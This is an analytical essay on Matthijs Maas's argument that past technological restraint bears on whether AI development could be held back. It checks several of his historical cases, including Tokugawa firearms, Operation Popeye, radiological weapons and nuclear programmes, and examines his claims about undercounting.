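# Matthijs Maas's "Paths Untaken": past technological restraint and what it implies for AI

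## The essay and the claim of inevitability it answers

Technological restraint means choosing not to build or use a technology when one could. *Paths Untaken* (2022) is a short Verfassungsblog essay on the subject by Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance and international law. Maas argues that societies have delayed, dropped or declined to build promising technologies more often than people remember, and that anyone who thinks restraint on advanced AI is hopeless should consider that record. He does not argue that AI development should stop.

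The essay appeared on Verfassungsblog, an academic blog about constitutional law, on 9 August 2022, as part of a debate called "Longtermism and the Law". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future, and the great many people who may live in it, should be a leading moral priority now. The setting explains some of the essay's emphasis, because Maas is writing for lawyers who have to decide which problems to work on, and he mostly wants research from them. He did part of the groundwork with a group at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. LawAI's staff page, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, now lists him as a senior research fellow at the institute and as the author of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025).

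Maas presented the work twice in 2023, which may be why the essay sometimes carries that date. The announcement for his online seminar on 25 April, Chalmers' *AI Ethics with Matthijs Maas* (2023), opens with the question of whether there is any hope of pausing or containing AI. A month earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, so the subject was much less unusual than it had been the previous summer. A podcast episode, *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023), followed on 6 June. Its notes describe the essay as a "primer" and Maas's online database of cases as "incomplete".

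Both descriptions still hold, because the fuller paper has apparently never appeared. In an undated forum comment, Maas said that the survey of cases would become "a paper / post within the next month or so". The comment links to the database but not to the essay, so the essay may be the post he had in mind. But when he reposted a lightly edited version of the essay, he also promised a longer treatment of the advantages and risks of pursuing restraint, and the selected recent publications on his LawAI page don't include one. The nearest successor is Maas's *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series on how differently technology could have developed. It addresses the narrower question of which historical societies count as evidence.

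### Relinquishment, restraint and delay

Maas starts from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which the computer scientist Bill Joy published in 2000. Joy considered the dangerous technologies that the new century might bring, including AI, and concluded that no shield against them would work. The Verfassungsblog essay quotes his view that the only realistic course left was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Joy saw the control of nuclear and biological weapons as precedents. Maas thinks Joy's picture of the particular dangers is dated in places, but the underlying question is not, and few people had pursued it: if long-term safety required giving up some powerful technology, could anyone bring that about?

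Maas defines restraint as "a decision to withhold indefinitely from the development, or at least deployment" of a technology. The decision must have no end date, so a six-month pause would not qualify. Withholding deployment alone is enough, so a state that works out how to build a weapon but decides never to field it does qualify. In a forum comment on the project, Maas also sorts cases by who did the restraining. Restraint can be unilateral (one actor decides on its own), coordinated (several actors act together), or imposed by an outside power.

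Delay is a looser notion that covers any technology that arrives years or centuries after it could have, whether or not anyone wanted it to be late. For example, weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and Maas says this was simply because nobody had spotted the opportunity.

Maas groups deliberate restraint and accidental delay under "the history of restraint", but they support different conclusions. A long accidental delay is decent evidence that technologies don't arrive on a fixed schedule. It is much weaker evidence that a government could hold one back on purpose, which is what Joy asked about.

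### The inevitability view at its strongest

Maas argues against the belief that someone will build a technology if it offers a large enough strategic or economic advantage, regardless of what anyone would prefer. Many people hold this belief more as a vague sense than as a theory, but two scholars have stated it precisely enough to argue with.

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the Technological Completion Conjecture. A technology is "possible" in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

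Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, which makes it harder to refute than it looks. If every government refuses to fund some line of research, progress still continues in neighbouring fields. Bostrom expects that either an indirect route to the same capability will then open up, or instruments and understanding will improve so much that on the direct route "even a tiny effort will succeed". A ban therefore has to hold while the capability it forbids becomes easier to achieve.

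Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. It would fail if some capability were physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever reached it. It would also fail if people never developed a technology that they could have developed, even though science continued, and no other technology supplied the same capability. That second case would be permanent restraint in Maas's sense. The conjecture is compatible with temporary restraint, even a delay of three centuries, because it sets no timetable. It also leaves open restraint on deployment, which Maas's definition allows for, since Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

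Allan Dafoe's theory, which he called "military–economic adaptationism" in his earlier academic work, is that rivalry over wealth and security acts on societies somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms. Dafoe is a social scientist who by 2025 was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, he recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything and only opens a door. He replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

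In this mechanism, most groups can at first ignore a new technology. Then one group uses it and gains an edge. Pressure from that group eventually reaches all the others, who either adopt the technology or lose their resources to the group that did. This can happen even if nobody wants it to. Much of the pressure acts in advance, because rulers and firms can see what might happen to them and adjust before it does.

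Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study particular decisions up close tend to conclude that individuals and ideas mattered, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that no one chose. He compares this to studying water, where wind and thrown stones make ripples but the Moon still moves the tide. This argument is awkward for Maas, whose evidence is largely a collection of individual cases. A determinist of Dafoe's sort can accept that people's choices mattered in nearly all of them and still hold that no one chose the long-term trends.

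Maas also uses Dafoe's main historical example. As Dafoe tells it, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns gave up firearms and kept to a samurai order for 200 years or more, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and made that way of life untenable. The choice was real but "time limited", because it could last only as long as the Western powers left Japan alone. Maas lists the same firearms ban as a 250-year delay. Both readings seem reasonable to me in outline, but they address different questions, namely why the restraint ended and how long it lasted.

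Japan's example suggests that a society may not be able to reject a useful weapon permanently, but that it can do so for long enough to matter, since Japan's rejection lasted two centuries. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, added that Japan was an island and hard to invade, which gave it a freedom that a state on the Asian steppe would have lacked.

Dafoe makes a related argument about AI. The basic ideas for training neural networks, the kind of system behind current AI, had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any PhD student could experiment, and somebody would have discovered how well the ideas worked. The breakthrough could therefore only have come within a fairly narrow period. Maas instead argues that early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach, which may have set neural networks back by decades.

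Dafoe concedes a weakness in the theory. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which can change the strength of its selection pressure. He thinks the pressure persists, though, because warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

A determinist can also discount the older cases. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes in *No True Scotland*, held that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" yet guided it. On that view, a shogun's gun ban or the late arrival of a loom doesn't count against determinism, because it predates the conditions under which determinism applies. Maas replies that premodern societies were far from static, and that nobody has found a principled line between "true" technological civilisations and the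 rest. This is a good reason to keep the older cases, but it doesn't show that they should count as much as modern ones, and Maas leaves their weighting open. He also grants that competition can play a large role in the history of technology, but defers a proper discussion to later writing.

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas reports the two doubts about restraint that make up the inevitability view of AI. First, each company or state has a strong incentive to continue even at some risk, because AI promises large military and economic advantages, and any that holds back alone may just be overtaken by less scrupulous developers. Second, a global ban would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce, because the stakes are high, the technology moves fast, and the same systems have civilian and military uses.

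Others have made the claim of inevitability more bluntly. In October 2025 a writer for the Cosmos Institute set out to rebut four claims by Mechanize, an AI startup: that the "tech tree", the branching order in which inventions become possible, is "discovered, not forged"; that people do not control their technological trajectory; that full automation is inevitable; and that it is desirable. The last claim is separate from the question of whether anyone could prevent automation.

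### What Maas does and does not claim

Three questions about restraint on AI are easy to confuse: whether it is desirable, whether it is viable (meaning that someone could achieve and sustain it), and whether it is better than the alternatives.

Maas mostly reports other people's views on desirability. Longtermists were among the first to warn that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, but they have generally wanted people to build it eventually. They expect a safe version to bring scientific progress and wealth and to help against other catastrophes, and on some moral theories AI systems could matter in their own right. Maas says that even a longtermist might favour giving up some forms of AI permanently, for instance if convinced that aligning them (making them act according to human values) was "astronomically unlikely" to succeed, though he doesn't say that it is.

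The best-known alternative is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down hazardous ones. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces an early attempt to the Mohists of ancient China, who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical. Maas mentions the strategy but does not compare its prospects with those of restraint.

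Maas argues only about whether restraint is viable. In a disclaimer to the reposted version, he wrote that "it is not yet my view that restraint is warranted as a strategy". He added that restraint did not yet compare well with other work on AI governance, though he expected it to be worth exploring. The abstract for the Chalmers seminar includes a similar warning that the historical record does not make restraint "an easy or wise or competitive strategy".

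It is useful to separate whether restraint is viable from whether it is desirable, but how desirable it is depends partly on what kind of restraint is achievable. A ban that only the most careful developers obeyed would be viable in a limited sense but might leave everyone worse off, which is the worry about less scrupulous developers that Maas reports.

With those limits in place, the argument has four steps:

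1. **Many cases exist.** States, firms and inventors have often delayed, abandoned or never built technologies that looked promising, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates, many of which he says still need much further analysis.
2. **People undercount them.** A weapon that exists is hard to forget, while one that nobody built tends to end up in a footnote.
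3. **So people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint on AI.** This is an outside-view argument, one that estimates a chance from the record of similar cases. Maas wants it to complement the inside view, which looks at the details of AI itself, and he concedes that AI lacks several features that seem to have made past restraint easier.
4. **So restraint deserves study as a backup.** Maas calls it "a key backup strategy", in case holding back AI ever proves necessary, while allowing that the prospects of any one route to it may remain poor.

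## The catalogue of cases, checked against the historical record

The first step in Maas's argument rests on his longlist, the online database of about 160 candidate cases. Maas assesses how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He calls these assessments subjective. A case can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a government might give up a weapon completely because it already had a better one, which would be strong restraint but a poor guide to AI.

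Maas's Verfassungsblog essay contains a sample of the list: six causes of delay, then ten entries on technologies that someone deliberately dropped or never pursued.

| Group | Reason Maas gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nobody saw the opportunity | Flying shuttle in weaving |
| Delay | Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed |
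| Delay | Local cultural preferences | Electric cars in the US |
| Delay | Government policy | Tokugawa firearms ban |
| Delay | Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme |
| Delay | Earlier technical choices drew money elsewhere | Neural networks (the "hardware lottery") |
| Abandonment | Risks and treaty commitments | US nuclear-powered cruise missiles and space-based missile defence |
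| Abandonment | Treaties | Weather control in the Vietnam War |
| Abandonment | None | Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb |
| Abandonment | None | Most of some 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes |
| Abandonment | None | "Death dust" (radiological weapons) |
| Abandonment | A committee's decision | OGAS, an early Soviet "internet" |
| Abandonment | None | Various bioweapons programmes, slowed or limited |
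| Abandonment | None | Project Westford, a belt of copper needles in orbit for radio communication |
| Abandonment | Conflicts of interest, or risk and cost | French hovertrains; nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Abandonment | Money moved to applied computing | A ten-year US military project to build "machines that think" |

Half of the entries on abandonment list no reason for it. The entries also group together projects that were dropped at very different stages. Teller's bomb never got past the design stage, while Project Westford put its needles into orbit before the United States gave it up.

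A reader of the reposted essay objected that many of the examples concern a setback in one or two countries. Infighting delayed India's bomb, for instance, but several other states already had one. Skeptics generally accept that a policy could slow AI in one country but doubt that it would slow AI overall.

Six of the entries are worth checking in detail, both for whether events happened as Maas describes and for whether anyone chose the outcome.

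### Electric cars

Maas says electric cars had an equal share of the US market in the 1900s. He says they then declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and because petrol cars suited a new taste for touring.

One reader of the reposted essay found this very hard to believe and suspected that batteries were the cause instead, posting a chart that showed lithium-ion batteries improving from 80 to about 300 watt-hours per kilogram since the early 1990s. Another reader replied that technical and cultural causes are hard to separate. That reader argued that people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand, and that investors might have paid for better ones if buyers had valued their cleanliness more. The first reader asked for numbers and objected that this explanation required too many things to be true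 and described too weak an effect.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, had already used data on more than 36,000 passenger car models to estimate what determined American carmakers' choice between petrol and electricity. They found that the slow spread of electricity supply was a key factor.

Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* links the car industry's choice of petrol to the lack of a wide electricity network, which meant that makers of electric cars could sell only in and around cities. Private utilities saw little profit in supplying households, and federal loans for rural electrification came only with the New Deal in the 1930s. By then the industry had been committed to petrol for about two decades, so it didn't change course as the network grew.

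The historical record counts against both the battery explanation and Maas's. Electric cars in the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge, partly because they were small and light. They cost more than petrol cars, but not more relative to their performance.

Taalbi and Nielsen also simulated a history in which electricity networks spread 15 or 20 years earlier, and found that this would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts the electric share at 68–79% in the 20-year version. That range looks too precise for a counterfactual simulation. Taalbi and Nielsen themselves think the most plausible outcome was a split, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

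Maas's explanation is partly right about touring, because drivers could not tour in electric cars where there was nowhere to charge them. Some buyers may also have thought petrol cars manlier, but that seems at best a minor cause. Nobody decided to hold electric cars back, so this was not deliberate restraint, and Maas does classify the case as delay.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas and Dafoe both cite the Tokugawa firearms ban. Most English-language accounts of it draw on *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free.

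Historians of Japan have rejected this since the 1980s, as Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains. She notes that a few historians abroad, including David Howell, have refuted it too. The counts of guns are hard to reconcile with any ban:

- In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200.
- In 1745, the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting. By 1836 they had 586.
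- After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. His replacement gave them back in 1639.

Enomoto says the rules mostly concerned who could carry weapons, especially swords, because rulers wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Villagers used guns to hunt and to protect crops, and villages decided who was trustworthy enough to have one. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. When villagers brought guns to a protest, they fired them as signals.

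The shogunate did hold back guns in another way. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became farm tools for commoners and marks of rank for warriors. The government restricted who could make and sell them, and production in the gunsmithing town of Sakai fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year by around 1700. The Japanese knew of flintlocks, a better firing mechanism, from 1643, but flintlocks remained diplomatic gifts and objects of study. Even so, an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation.

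Japan's rulers therefore licensed guns and limited their production, but they did not choose to give them up. The case can't show that a society can reject a useful weapon for two centuries. This correction weakens Dafoe's example more than his theory of competition, because with no serious war at home or abroad, nobody had much reason to improve the gun until Western powers arrived with better ones.

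### Rainmaking in the Vietnam War

In Operation Popeye, US aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to increase rainfall on enemy supply routes. Maas says that treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather control programmes, but the treaties came after the programmes had ended.

Reade's history of the operation, *Perception-vs-Reality* (2024), dates it to 1966–72. The New York Times exposed it on 3 July 1972, and the Air Force shut it down two days later, according to the aviation history site Historic Wings (2013). FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention* records that in the same month the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible.

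The treaty came years later. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes how legislators began pushing for one after the details became public, and how US officials then approached the Soviet Union. The UN General Assembly backed the text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It opened for signature in May 1977, according to an editors' note to Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* (1975), and took effect in October 1978. The US Senate did not approve it until November 1979, seven years after the last flight.

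The halt to military weather modification is one of the essay's clearer examples of chosen restraint. It began unilaterally, under public pressure, and was coordinated later. But the United States was already leaving Vietnam, so it gave up little by stopping. The ban also covers only hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Peaceful cloud seeding remains legal, and China does it on a very large scale.

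### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Maas correctly says that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned such weapons. *Death Dust*, a comparative history of the known programmes by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, adds Iraq, which tested three prototypes in the 1980s, and probably Egypt. The book found no evidence that any country deployed a radiological weapon.

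The American programme had supporters among scientists and some military officials but never won over the armed services, Congress or the White House. It had production problems and no compelling military purpose, and it lost the competition for money to chemical and nuclear weapons. For example, three of the book's authors told Kaplan in an interview, also titled *Death Dust*, that the programme had chosen the isotope tantalum-182 for its weapon but had no dedicated facilities to make it, because plutonium for bombs came first. US intelligence also failed to notice how much the Soviet Union was doing, which made the programme seem less urgent.

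The Soviet programme started in 1947 and lasted about a decade. Potter and colleagues attribute its end to changing threats, the departure of its main advocates, bureaucratic obstacles and, again, competition from chemical and nuclear weapons. Health and safety mattered less. British interest had almost ended by 1952, the year Britain first tested a nuclear bomb.

Even so, the outcome was "by no means preordained", as Bidgood, Meyer and Potter write in *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, and faulty intelligence could easily have pushed the Americans the other way. But the case is weak evidence against the inevitability view. Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and governments dropped this weapon largely because they had other ways to kill large numbers of people. They chose to stop, as Maas's definition requires, but they gave up very little capability by doing so.

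The reposted essay also says that the three states abandoned the weapons "even after an attempted treaty ban had failed", which is again misleading about the order of events. The Americans and Soviets had stopped work by the late 1950s and did not submit a draft treaty until July 1979. When it failed to win enough support, they did not resume work.

That may be changing. Bidgood and colleagues point to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone that reportedly carries a warhead encased in cobalt to increase contamination. It would use a nuclear explosion, so it falls outside the usual definition of a radiological weapon, but its purpose is similar.

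### Nuclear weapons programmes

The essay's most important entry is the claim that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had "undertaken or considered". That total depends heavily on the word "considered". Scholars who count these programmes usually separate states that explored the option, states that seriously pursued a bomb and states that acquired one. A total in the thirties has to include many states that only explored the option, whose officials may have done little more than commission studies, and it changes with how much exploration is enough to count.

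Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. On Maas's range, 22 to 29 states therefore either stopped before they had a bomb or gave it up. That is 71% to 76% of the total, so "the majority" is right. A stricter definition of a programme would lower the share, because it would mostly exclude states that never got very far.

Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for different reasons. Sweden prepared for a bomb for about two decades, then decided against it after long domestic argument and with some confidence that the United States would help defend it against the Soviet Union. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. Iraq was forced to stop. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after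 the 1991 Gulf War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave governments that had doubts about building a bomb some assurance that their neighbours would also hold back.

This one line of the essay therefore covers unilateral, coordinated and imposed restraint. It is also the best evidence for Maas in the sample. Nuclear weapons worked, everyone knew that they worked, and many states that could have afforded them went without. A simple version of the inevitability view would not have predicted that. But these states limited how many countries had the bomb. None of them prevented its invention, and it already existed by the time most of them faced the choice.

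### Two cancelled weapons that came back

Maas's first entry on abandonment covers projects that he says the US held back from because of risks and treaty commitments. Two of them are useful tests of how long such decisions last.

In Project Pluto, US engineers designed a cruise missile with a nuclear reactor for an engine, which could have stayed in the air for a very long time. They successfully ran the reactor on the ground, and the government cancelled the project in July 1964. The missile would have spread radioactive exhaust along its route, possibly over allies. The Pentagon also had little use for it, because ballistic missiles could by then reach the same targets much faster.

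In March 2018, Vladimir Putin announced Burevestnik, a Russian missile of the same general type. In October 2025 the Russian military reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Putin ordered preparations for deploying it. The United States has kept to its decision for six decades, but that did not stop Russia from building the weapon.

Brilliant Pebbles was a plan to put many small interceptors in orbit to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. The Clinton administration cancelled it in 1993. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited weapons of this kind, but the plan was also expensive, and the Soviet Union, the enemy it was meant for, no longer existed. The United States left the treaty in 2002 but did not build the interceptors in the two decades that followed, which suggests that the treaty was not the main obstacle.

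In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the development of space-based interceptors as part of the missile defence plan now called Golden Dome, and the Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts that November. Neither the interceptors nor Burevestnik had entered service by the start of 2026, but both were active programmes.

Both cancellations were choices that held for decades. Neither had an end date, so both met Maas's definition at the time, but that did not make them permanent. Longlist entries that are correct when Maas adds them can be out of date a few years later, as these now are.

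### How the six entries hold up

In every case but Japan's guns, five of the six, the technology did stall or people did stop using it. Governments decided to stop in four cases: rainmaking, radiological weapons, most of the nuclear programmes and the two American projects. That is a reasonable result for a preliminary list, although governments gave up little by abandoning radiological weapons, some of the nuclear decisions came from outside, and the two American decisions did not keep the weapons from returning.

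The explanations hold up much less well against the historical record. Maas gives a cause for four of the six entries. Japan had no general ban on guns, and no treaty ended the rainmaking. Masculinity explains little about electric cars. The American cancellations were due partly to risk and treaty commitments, but also to cost and the lack of a military need.

The list is therefore more reliable about which technologies stalled than about why. This is a serious weakness because Maas wants lawyers to learn from these cases which interventions work. A lawyer who relied on the weather entry would conclude that negotiating a treaty can stop a secret military programme, but the treaty came only after a newspaper story.

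Six entries out of about 160 can't establish an error rate, and they weren't a random sample. But they come from the selection Maas published, and there is no obvious reason to expect the entries he had not yet analysed to be more accurate.

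## The argument that history undercounts restraint

Even an accurate longlist would contain only the cases people had noticed. Maas thinks people overlook many others, and that this makes them too pessimistic about restraint.

Maas begins by arguing that people who judge by the examples that come to mind will underestimate how common technological restraint has been. Weapons that exist, and treaties that failed to stop them, are easier to recall than projects that never got past planning. Officials considered and dropped some projects without leaving a public record. Other technologies are so absent from modern life that no one thinks of them as having once been an option.

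Maas also thinks people misinterpret the cases they do remember. When a state declines to build a technology, observers tend to conclude that it could never have worked and that the state knew this. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he imagines them adding that the state's leaders "would have raced for it if they thought there was a chance". This habit makes the inevitability view very hard to refute, because observers can dismiss every apparent counterexample as a technology that was never promising.

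Maas accepts that this reading is sometimes right. Some governments did stop because a project looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, while others stopped because of infighting, instability or diplomatic haggling. Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI developers will hold back out of caution. But Maas's broader point is that infeasibility isn't the only thing that stops a technology, and the cases of infighting support that too.

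Secrecy can also hide technologies that states built, which makes restraint look more common than it was. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, so for years an outsider could have listed it as a case of restraint. Maas doesn't discuss this kind of error.

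### The comparison with the anthropic shadow

Maas compares these gaps in the record to the "anthropic shadow", an idea from research on extinction. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from how often they have happened. But nobody could find a catastrophe in Earth's past that ended all life, because nobody would be here to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on the record are therefore systematically too low for such catastrophes.

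With both restraint and extinction, whether an event appears in the record depends on how it turned out. The comparison is otherwise poor, because no observer can find their own species' extinction in the past, whereas a cancelled weapon often leaves memos, budgets and retired engineers. A historian with access to the right archive can find such cases, and Maas's longlist is an attempt to collect them.

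The anthropic shadow may not distort estimates as its proponents thought. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, grants that, given life's survival, the true rate of potentially fatal eruptions is probably higher than the observed rate. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. He shows that these effects cancel out in a simple model, so the observed rate is a fair guide.

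Thomas contrasts this with a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She can learn almost nothing about smaller fish from her catch, because she would have caught none however many there were. Maas's problem is much more like hers, because the public would forget unbuilt technologies whether restraint was common or rare. Thomas's criticism therefore doesn't weaken Maas's argument.

Taken literally, the anthropic shadow would work against Maas's argument. If someone had built a technology that killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the failure of restraint, so any surviving record of the most dangerous technologies would leave out that kind of failure. Maas would do better to drop the comparison and call the problem ordinary selection bias.

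### How large the error could be, and in which direction

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose inventors propose 100 feasible technologies and 120 that could never work. People build 60 of the feasible ones and forgo the other 40. Records survive for 95% of the technologies people built and 30% of the rest.

| Invented example | Actual number | Number with surviving records |
|---|---|---|
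| Feasible, built | 60 | 57 |
| Feasible, forgone | 40 | 12 |
| Infeasible | 120 | 36 |

If we leave out the infeasible proposals for now, a historian who finds records of 69 technologies, 12 of which people gave up, would calculate a restraint rate of 17%, when the true rate is 40%. If the historian also makes the mistake Maas describes and dismisses half of those 12 as unworkable, the rate falls to 6 out of 63, or about 10%.

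Now suppose the historian makes the opposite mistake and counts all 36 recorded infeasible proposals as restraint. That gives 48 cases out of 105, or 46%, which is higher than the true rate of 40%. If the records contained 26 of these proposals instead of 36, the errors would cancel and the historian would get 40% by luck.

A count of past restraint can therefore be too low or too high, probably depending on who is counting. Someone who believes technology is inevitable and relies on memory is likely to count too few cases, while someone who sets out to collect them is more likely to count too many. For example, Maas lists the American military programme to build "machines that think", which ended in the early 1990s. Computers were then far too slow for anything like current AI, so the programme's managers may have given up very little. Maas warns that his survey "may be a low estimate".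 He grants that some projects ended because they looked unviable, but doesn't say that including them could make the estimate too high.

### What a list of cases can establish

The example can give percentages only because it assumes a total number of feasible technologies. The longlist has no such total, and Maas has no matching count of the technologies that went ahead, so the list can't show how often restraint happens.

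It's also unclear what the denominator should include. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that the range of possible technologies is probably vast, because inventors make new ones by combining old ones, and that people have explored it haphazardly. If every possible combination counted, almost all of them would be unbuilt, but that wouldn't be evidence of whether people can resist a technology they want.

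Maas can reply that he doesn't need a rate, because he only wants to make pessimists somewhat less pessimistic. Someone who expected to find five good cases of restraint and finds 40 should change their mind a little, whatever the denominator. This seems right to me, but only if the cases survive checking, and it doesn't establish how much anyone should change their mind. Where a natural denominator exists, as it roughly does for nuclear weapons programmes, the rate is much more informative than the number of cases.

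Another objection is that even many cases of restraint are compatible with a strong tendency for advantageous technologies to be built. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an advocacy post, calls past restraint an "existence proof" and concludes that inevitability is "a choice, not a physical law". One genuine case does refute the claim that someone will build every advantageous technology, but few careful determinists believe that. Dafoe's theory, for instance, leaves room for exceptions. Clancy thinks policy can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms "will tend to show up eventually".

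The best reply is that a tendency can be strong without being unlimited. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, suspects in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who worry about AI often treat any force above zero as if it were arbitrarily strong, for example by counting a temporary halt as no halt at all, or by calling a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She admits that this may be unfair, but if people do think this way, the historical cases are a useful corrective. However, this reply mostly defends delay, while Maas defines restraint as indefinite.

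Maas's boldest claim is that the record of restraint is "better than would be expected from the perspective of rational interests". To test this, we would first need to know which technologies self-interested states would be expected to build. Maas doesn't specify this, and in some of his cases, such as radiological weapons, restraint looks like what we would expect from self-interested states.

The same sentence also claims that the record is better than people at the time often expected, which is easier to check. In March 1963, for instance, President Kennedy said he saw a possibility of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Kennedy was giving a warning, so his numbers may have been too high, and one prediction doesn't prove much. But comparing the record with a collection of forecasts from the time would be a fairer test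 than comparing it with an unstated theory of what rational states do.

### AI Impacts' stricter test

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* comes closer to specifying what actors would do out of self-interest. It looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This excludes weavers who never thought of a flying shuttle and generals who cancelled a weapon they had no use for. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts investigated three cases and estimated how much each technology would have been worth.

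In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger studies a form of geoengineering that sprays particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. He puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year after costs.

No country has tried geoengineering, and Heninger traces this to opposition to the research. Before 2006, a taboo kept publications to one or two papers a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. But as of March 2023, neither of the two outdoor experiments attempted since 2010 had gone ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made the research hard to fund, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Opponents objected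 that nobody had shown geoengineering to be safe, which would have required experiments.

This is good evidence that a small group can hold back research, but weaker evidence that countries are resisting a temptation to deploy. The particles would act within months or years and the worst of the warming is still to come, so governments can wait. AI Impacts isn't surprised that none has gone ahead yet.

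The nuclear power study has the same main title, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), and compares countries:

- **United States:** Safety rules grew stricter and kept changing, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that under better rules, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Switching 20% of American electricity from coal would then save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution.
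- **Germany:** Closing half of its reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion a year.
- **Italy:** It shut all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones.
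- **France:** It gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, so Heninger doesn't count it as a case of resistance.

The American figure depends heavily on the assumption that nuclear power would have replaced coal. If it replaced natural gas instead, Heninger's estimate falls to about 2,000 lives a year and almost no direct saving. Gas had already replaced much of the country's coal by 2022. It is also doubtful that Germany and Italy meet the project's own definition. Their voters largely feared accidents at home, so the harm was external to the power companies but not to the people who made the decision.

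In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks that such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' index of cases, estimates that $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives were at stake. The main obstacle was ethical concern, which institutional review boards enforced. These boards are blamed for approving trials that go wrong but get little credit for those that go well.

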